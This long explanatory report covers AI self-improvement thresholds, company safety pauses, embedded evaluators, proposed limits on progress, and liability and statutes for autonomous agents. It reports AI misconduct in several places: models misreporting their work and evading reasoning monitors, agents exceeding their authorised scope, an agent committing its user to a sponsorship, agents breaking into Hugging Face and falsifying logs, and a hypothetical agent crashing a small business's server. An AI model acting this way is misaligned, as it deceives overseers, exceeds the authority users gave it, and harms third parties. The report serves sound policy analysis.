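OpenAI had to have safeguards in place before it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November because the model had reached High for self-improvement. The system card, quoted by thezvi, describes how a model that does AI research could corrupt work that later decisions depend on. Such a model might alter test results, produce unsuitable training data, or mislead researchers about an experiment. It might also obtain passwords or model weights and run without authorisation.

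OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, strengthened containment during internal training and evaluation, and tightened access to versions of the model that refuse fewer requests. It is hard to tell how much of this the High rating caused, because Astra had also reached Critical for cybersecurity, which calls for many of the same protections.

On most alignment tests, both GPT-6.2 models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work. Such omissions mislead researchers who rely on the reports, which is one of the dangers OpenAI had just described. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. thezvi praises OpenAI for admitting that the model met the threshold, but doubts that the safeguards would be enough when it matters most.

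OpenAI made the decision itself. Under the 2025 framework, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Outside groups tested Astra's biological and cyber abilities, and one, Sequitur Research, found large improvements in biology where OpenAI's own tests showed little progress. A similar outside check on self-improvement would be most useful for a model like GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI placed below High, because if that rating were wrong, the model would lack the safeguards it needs.

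If a model reached Critical for self-improvement, the 2025 framework would require OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI has already rated a model Critical for cybersecurity, a level that applies if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In early August, the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists some of the added protections, including stricter isolation and encryption of checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights).

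Critical self-improvement would be harder to handle. OpenAI can withhold cyber abilities from most customers, but a model that automates AI research is dangerous mainly inside the company, where staff have the strongest reasons to use that ability.

### Objections to the thresholds

A threshold can trigger too late. If OpenAI's progress became five times as fast and the company waited three months to confirm that the change would last, it would by then have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate. A superhuman AI research scientist would also count as Critical, and might appear sooner, but OpenAI would need a convincing way to recognise one. None of the five tests it used for GPT-6.2 Astra requires the model to choose a research question. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests missed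 and staff discovered only after they started using a model internally.

The companies do allow themselves to act early. Anthropic's threshold includes progress the company expects, and its November announcement relied on this. OpenAI acted in August before it was sure that Astra had reached Critical. This flexibility helps only when a company is willing to act on uncertain evidence.

Companies also largely certify themselves. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report before publication. Anthropic gave METR more information when METR reviewed the company's February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic shared five passages it had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR still criticised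 the report, so outside reviewers can accept a company's help and disagree with it. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But the companies cooperated voluntarily in every case, so any of them could refuse the next review.

The required safeguards are often vague too. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" doesn't specify an acceptable probability of harm, so two careful people could disagree about whether OpenAI has met that standard. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman accept that interpreting safety standards will always take some judgement. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, agrees that such disputes are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather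 a government settled them than the company that wants to use the model.

Finally, a company that tests only newly trained models can miss capability gains from a better scaffold, as Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues warned. OpenAI's 2025 framework partly addresses this by also covering agents that substantially raise capability, including those that only staff use, but someone still has to notice the increase. If the speed-up agent edited its own scaffold every night, the company would need to retest it daily or decide in advance how large a change requires a new test.

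### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed work several times in the second half of 2026:

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | Internal access to a model built for long tasks | Unknown |
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
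| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The first phase of training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* gives the company's August dates, and Anthropic described its own August pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Anthropic also halted outside cyber evaluations that month.

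No self-improvement threshold caused any of these stops. OpenAI paused in July and September after its staff noticed failures. The clearest case of a threshold working as designed was in August, when the possibility of Critical cyber ability led OpenAI to suspend internal work on Astra that did not meet its stricter controls.

OpenAI also shelved a release, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* likewise attributes the decision to safety concerns. OpenAI did release a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists its successor at the same price. The decision delayed OpenAI's next flagship only briefly, as GPT-6.2 Astra came out about seven weeks later. That model was no better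 than GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and alignment, and will extend the November delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The delay was not a response to any incident. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading isn't enough to tell why investors bought, but it gives no sign that they punished the company for waiting.

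Anthropic had already weakened its commitment to such pauses in February, when it removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy therefore leaves Anthropic free to continue in a close race, when a company is most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the company would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, objects that Amodei doesn't explain how he would find this out.

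### Evaluators inside the companies

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

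On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe their tasks. Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has about six weeks to assess how good OpenAI's alignment tests are. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

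This is much less than Altman promised. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was central to Amodei's proposal. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired call the arrangement a retreat. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support them. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often gets to approve the members of the research teams.

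OpenAI answers that the terms balance access against security and confidentiality, and that this is only a first phase. Some of the terms protect the evaluators' independence. For example, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. However, if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that it declined.

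thezvi thinks that Anthropic hasn't given its evaluators full employee-like access either, partly because both companies want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence behind METR's October assessment.

### Proposals for common limits

A company that slows down alone may fall behind, so several proposals would bind every leading developer. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* suggested as early as 2023 that developers might agree to limit how much AI capability grows each year, and that an international body like the one that inspects nuclear facilities might check the most powerful projects.

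Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan, "pacing the frontier", would first place evaluators in each company, then have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally seek agreement with other governments. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made a similar case six days earlier in his essay *An Alien Mind*. *OpenAI scientist urges slowdown on AI race amid safety fears* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Pachocki called for voluntary slowdowns and for shared thresholds that auditors, governments or international bodies would enforce.

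#### Measuring the limit by perplexity

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed a measure for such a limit. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) explains that developers would agree not to pass a certain level of perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI much better. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the tokens that actually came next, then

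perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

For example, if the model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity.

Perplexity is attractive because it is a single number that falls steadily as models improve, and it takes longer to reach its limit than most benchmarks do. But it is hard to compare between companies because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If another company's model splits the same passage into six shorter tokens and predicts the whole passage equally well, its perplexity is 2. Companies would therefore have to agree on a common unit, such as the character, and on test passages that no model had seen in training. The Greek site InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that Pachocki accepts that comparisons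 between companies are difficult and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. It also doesn't capture gains from a better scaffold, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's, because changing the scaffold doesn't change the model's weights or, therefore, its perplexity.

Altman and Brockman took up the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding, so there should be limits on how far AI exceeds people. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. They would combine perplexity with other evaluations, which partly answers the objection about scaffolds. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models. But neither proposal specifies exactly what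 a company would have to demonstrate or who would enforce the limit. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its own models over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

#### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

On the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Under this rule, a new version of the speed-up agent could work on customers' scripts at once but not on its developer's training code. Anthropic has begun to observe a voluntary 14-day wait.

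Amodei's proposal directly targets the feedback between AI and AI research, and evaluators inside a company could check the dates. Someone would still have to judge which models are "significantly" more capable, and a company might release many improvements that were each too small to count.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much delay each measure would cause. In his group's model, a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates assume the wait applies to every small improvement, so Amodei's narrower rule would probably have a smaller effect. Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by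 only two or three days, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low, and all of the figures are very uncertain.

Amodei calls the six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is right that six weeks could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival. But a delay that sets one company back can still give the world very little extra time.

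### Objections to slowing down

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports the concern that tighter regulation could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over standards. In 2023, OpenAI proposed a limit that would apply only to the most capable models. This would exempt most newcomers, although audits would cost a small company more relative to its size once its models were capable enough to be covered. Competition law may also be an obstacle, because rivals who agree to slow their products down can look like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some useful kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without the government's support.

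Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September because "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That suspicion has some basis, since Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and for the same reason he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

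Lifland thinks this gets the order wrong. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume research as slowly as the competition allowed. He thinks making superhuman AI safe will take many years. Amodei puts the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most, so if Lifland is right, the United States can't get enough time by slowing down unilaterally.

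## Laws and responsibility for what agents do

A company can drop a limit it set for itself, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but a law binds every company it covers. Courts can also make companies pay for the harm their agents cause.

Suppose the engineer's company rents the speed-up agent from the firm that developed it. Her script downloads its training data from a small business's archive of satellite images. To reduce the time the script spends waiting, the agent changes it to open 5,000 connections to the archive at once, which nobody told the agent to do or expected it to do. The script passes its checks and runs faster, but the archive's server crashes, and the business loses $200,000 in sales over two days.

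The owner can't sue the agent. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that tort law, the law on compensation for harm, treats AI systems as objects that cannot bear responsibility, however autonomous they are. The owner could sue the developer, the company that deployed the agent, or the engineer who used it, although employers are usually liable for mistakes their staff make at work.

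Under a rule in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it, or that somebody else was more at fault.

### Negligence and foreseeability

To win a negligence claim, the owner has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and broke it, and that this caused a foreseeable loss. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, many of which its user could not have predicted. In this case, the engineer didn't choose the 5,000 connections. The developer is in a similar position, having never heard of the archive. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), courts have relied on the user's control and on what the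 developer could foresee, and agents reduce both.

Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how generally one describes it. Nobody could have predicted this particular crash, but anyone who followed the news in 2026 knew that agents sometimes interfere with other people's computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that, given the published incidents, deployers already ought to know about this kind of harm. If courts agree, each new disclosure will make it harder for a company to claim that it couldn't have foreseen the harm. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that general foreseeability can establish a duty of care, but notes that it doesn't settle how to divide the blame between developer and user.

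The owner must also show that the defendant was careless. American courts often use a test from the judge Learned Hand, who reasoned in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If such a job has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $200,000 loss, P × L is $200. The engineer could have capped the number of connections in a few minutes, so a court might well find her company careless. Approving all 300 of the agent's actions would have taken her ten hours and cost far more than $200, so this risk alone wouldn't have obliged her to do it.

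Even then, the archive's owner might get nothing, because courts in many countries rarely award damages in negligence cases for purely financial losses such as lost sales.

### Product liability

Under strict product liability, a claimant has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), American courts often refuse to treat software as a product because they see it as supplying only information and ideas. That reasoning fits a chatbot better than an agent that opens connections and runs code. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that some legal scholars would hold developers liable for defective design, or make them give up profits they earned unjustly at other people's expense. It adds that no settled doctrine yet covers the failures of autonomous agents.

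*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) is more optimistic about existing law, arguing that judges can adapt the rules they already use for machines such as self-driving cars. Those rules hold manufacturers responsible for defects and users responsible for careless use. The comparison is helpful, but the self-driving cases also show how hard it can be to establish the facts. When a test vehicle hit a motorcyclist, the parties disputed how much the safety driver and the car's own system had each contributed. An agent that chooses its own steps leaves even more room for such disputes.

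Responsibility is also harder to assign when an agent changes itself, because a manufacturer is generally not responsible for changes that somebody makes after the sale. If the speed-up agent had rewritten its own scaffold the previous week, the developer might call that a later modification, and the owner might reply that the product was working as designed.

The European Union has settled this point in the claimant's favour. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the revised Product Liability Directive covers software and makes producers strictly liable for defects that arise when a system learns after deployment. Member states must adopt the directive into national law by December 2026. If a claimant shows damage and the producer withholds technical evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective. But the directive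 compensates individuals, not businesses, so it would not help the archive's owner. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made negligence claims easier to prove.

### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal, who is bound by what the agent does within the authority the principal gave or appeared to give. *Operational Agency* points out that this relationship requires consent, duties of loyalty, and a shared understanding between two legal persons. Software is not a legal person. If agency law did apply to AI agents, the engineer's company would often have to answer for the agent's choices.

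American and Indian law both recognise contracts made by computer programs, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A person whose AI agent exceeds its instructions may therefore end up in a dispute over whether a deal the agent made is binding.

Yao describes such a case from early 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. When he said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

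Yao borrows the rules that courts use to divide responsibility among people who work together, without claiming that AI systems are legal agents. For example, an employer is usually responsible for an employee who makes a small detour on the job, but not for one who goes off on business of his own. For AI agents, responsibility would depend on where the agent departed from the task that the user had authorised. Heyneman had authorised the agent to contact people, but it never asked him about a sponsorship. The archive case is harder because the engineer had authorised faster data loading, and a few extra connections would have been an ordinary way to achieve it. It isn't obvious how many connections took the agent outside its task.

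To answer that question, a court needs a record of what happened. The archive's owner can see only a flood of connections from an unfamiliar address, while the developer and the deployer hold the agent's logs. Yao would make these logs the main evidence, but they are useful only if the agent can't alter them. This is a concern because the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

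### What the statutes require

Liability works after the harm. Several new laws instead require companies to take precautions beforehand.

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, lending and policing. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. Businesses that use the systems must assign oversight to people with enough training and authority. An agent that sorts job applications would be covered, but the speed-up agent would not, however autonomous it was, because speeding up code is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The oversight requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters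 Into Force* (2026).

The Act also has rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses this risk. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. About every three months, these companies must also send the state a summary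 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely, but gives companies less time to report incidents.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
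| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the date for SB 53, and a California State Assembly analysis records that legislators cut the bill's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The lower fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a much smaller share for the largest developers. The EU's maximum fine is therefore a far stronger deterrent.

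SB 53 also defines reportable incidents so narrowly that it might not cover the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents broke into another company's servers. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Falsified logs might meet this definition. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI would then have to argue about whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

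The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that takes two months to notice what its agents did can still report on time.

#### Audits in California

None of these duties is a general requirement for independent audits. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate auditors but don't require any AI company to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws will have to register from January 2029. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have interests that would impair their objectivity, and must keep their reports for at least ten years. The state will also certify some organisations to a higher standard. A company that chooses an audit may find it easier to defend itself in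 court.

One of the sponsors, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said the industry can't be expected to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. But while audits are voluntary, a company that expects a bad result can avoid one. Newsom may go further. On 18 September, he ordered officials to bring forward some of the deadlines by about a year and to consider placing auditors inside leading AI companies and developing a government-verified "kill switch".

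Another California law, SB 947, signed on 30 September, bars employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Such a rule is easy to apply because it doesn't depend on how capable the system is, but a manager could still approve every recommendation without reading it.

### Three gaps

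The EU and California laws deal unevenly with three situations that matter for autonomous agents:

| Situation | EU AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A system used only inside its developer | May cover it | Covers it, if the developer is large |
| An agent that changes after its assessment | Covers high-risk systems; may cover others | May cover it |
| A chain of agents from different firms | Covers suppliers to high-risk systems, but not agents that meet by chance | Does not cover the chain as a whole |

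The EU Act generally applies once a developer puts a model on the market, and it exempts research and development before that point. But its preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A company that uses an unreleased model for months to build its successor could claim the research exemption, and a regulator could reply that the model is already in regular use. SB 53 covers internal models more clearly, but it mainly requires assessment and paperwork. Developers send summaries of these assessments to the state in confidence, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't check them.

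The EU Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, unless the developer planned the change and covered it in the first assessment. That exception suits a system that adjusts a few settings as it learns. An agent that writes itself an unexpected new tool wouldn't qualify for the exception, but no one can reassess the agent until someone notices the tool. SB 53 requires a new public report when a company releases a "substantially modified" model, but the company sets the criteria for what counts as substantial in its own framework. A new scaffold leaves the weights unchanged, so a company could argue that the model is the same.

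The laws cover chains of agents least well. Suppose the speed-up agent asks a data supplier's agent for images, and that agent asks a third firm's agent to fetch them from the archive. The EU Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to have written agreements with firms that supply its components, but these three agents may never have dealt with each other. SB 53 places its duties on whoever trained a large model, so it doesn't cover a firm that only builds scaffolds on other companies' models. It also doesn't count harm that a model causes in combination with other software unless the model "materially" contributed. With three agents, each developer could say that another developer's model contributed more.

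### Official guidance and the White House accord

Governments have also published voluntary guidance on agents. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, advises companies to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, and to name people accountable for it. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026 that includes work on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they are allowed to do. Neither creates penalties, but a court could use such guidance to judge what a careful company would have done. Zheng and colleagues similarly place accountability, at their highest level of permission, with the organisation that delegated its authority to the agent.

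The main US federal commitment is also voluntary. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all three. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

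That promise covers what happened at Hugging Face more directly than SB 53 does, but the accord has no penalty for breaking it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October (by about 1 February 2027), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). He didn't signal any move towards binding rules in November, when he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military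 SI*.

### The US-China dialogue

An agent's break-in to a foreign computer could be mistaken for a government attack. In September, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Before their next meeting, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that it was unclear what would count as an incident or who would be at each end of the channel.

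Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in the United States or China would be a likely trigger. He said both governments first need domestic rules that require companies to report serious incidents. The United States is weak on this point. California may pass the reports it receives to the federal government, but SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly that a company might not have to report an agent that entered a Chinese website and did little damage.

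The two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this, so the two sides have no shared definition of a major operation or of how much a person must do to count as involved.

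### Identifiers, records and insurance

*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes technical infrastructure that would link every agent to a legally responsible person or company in real time. In the example, each of the 5,000 connections would have carried an identifier traceable to the engineer's company. The archive could have blocked the connections or telephoned the engineer, and its owner would have known whom to sue. In a chain of agents, each would add its own identifier so that investigators could trace the request back to its source.

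Somebody would have to run the register, and websites would have to check it. Identifiers could also let websites track what people do through their agents, unless the register revealed names only in a dispute. Criminals would not register, and an agent that used stolen credentials could appear to belong to somebody else. Identifiers would therefore help most with accidents caused by agents whose owners follow the rules, as in the archive case.

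An identifier shows whose agent it was, but not why it acted. To help establish why, Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard that would require developers to build agents that check their limits before acting, disclose uncertainty, confirm their plans with the user, and keep logs that could serve as evidence. The EU AI Act already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and their users to keep the logs for at least six months. Full records can contain passwords, trade secrets and customers' private data, so the longer a company keeps them, the more a breach could expose. Frequent confirmations would also add to the engineer's workload.

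Even when the responsible party is known, it may be unable to pay. *The Agent Economy* (2026) considers three remedies: making the agent's creator or operator fully liable, requiring every agent to have insurance, and having agents put up cryptocurrency as collateral. It recommends starting with full liability and gradually moving to the other two, because fully liable operators would control their agents tightly and so limit what the agents can do. For agents that can damage other people's systems, tight control seems more like a benefit. Collateral also protects victims only up to the amount deposited, so a $10,000 deposit would leave the archive's owner $190,000 short.

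Insurance could cover the whole loss, and insurers might charge less to companies that cap connections or commission audits. But to set a premium, an insurer has to know how often agents cause harm. If an average incident costs $100,000 and happens in 2% of long jobs, the premium has to be at least $2,000 per job. If it happens in one long job in 500,000, 20 cents is enough. The incidents OpenAI has disclosed fit either rate, so an insurer couldn't use them to choose between these premiums.
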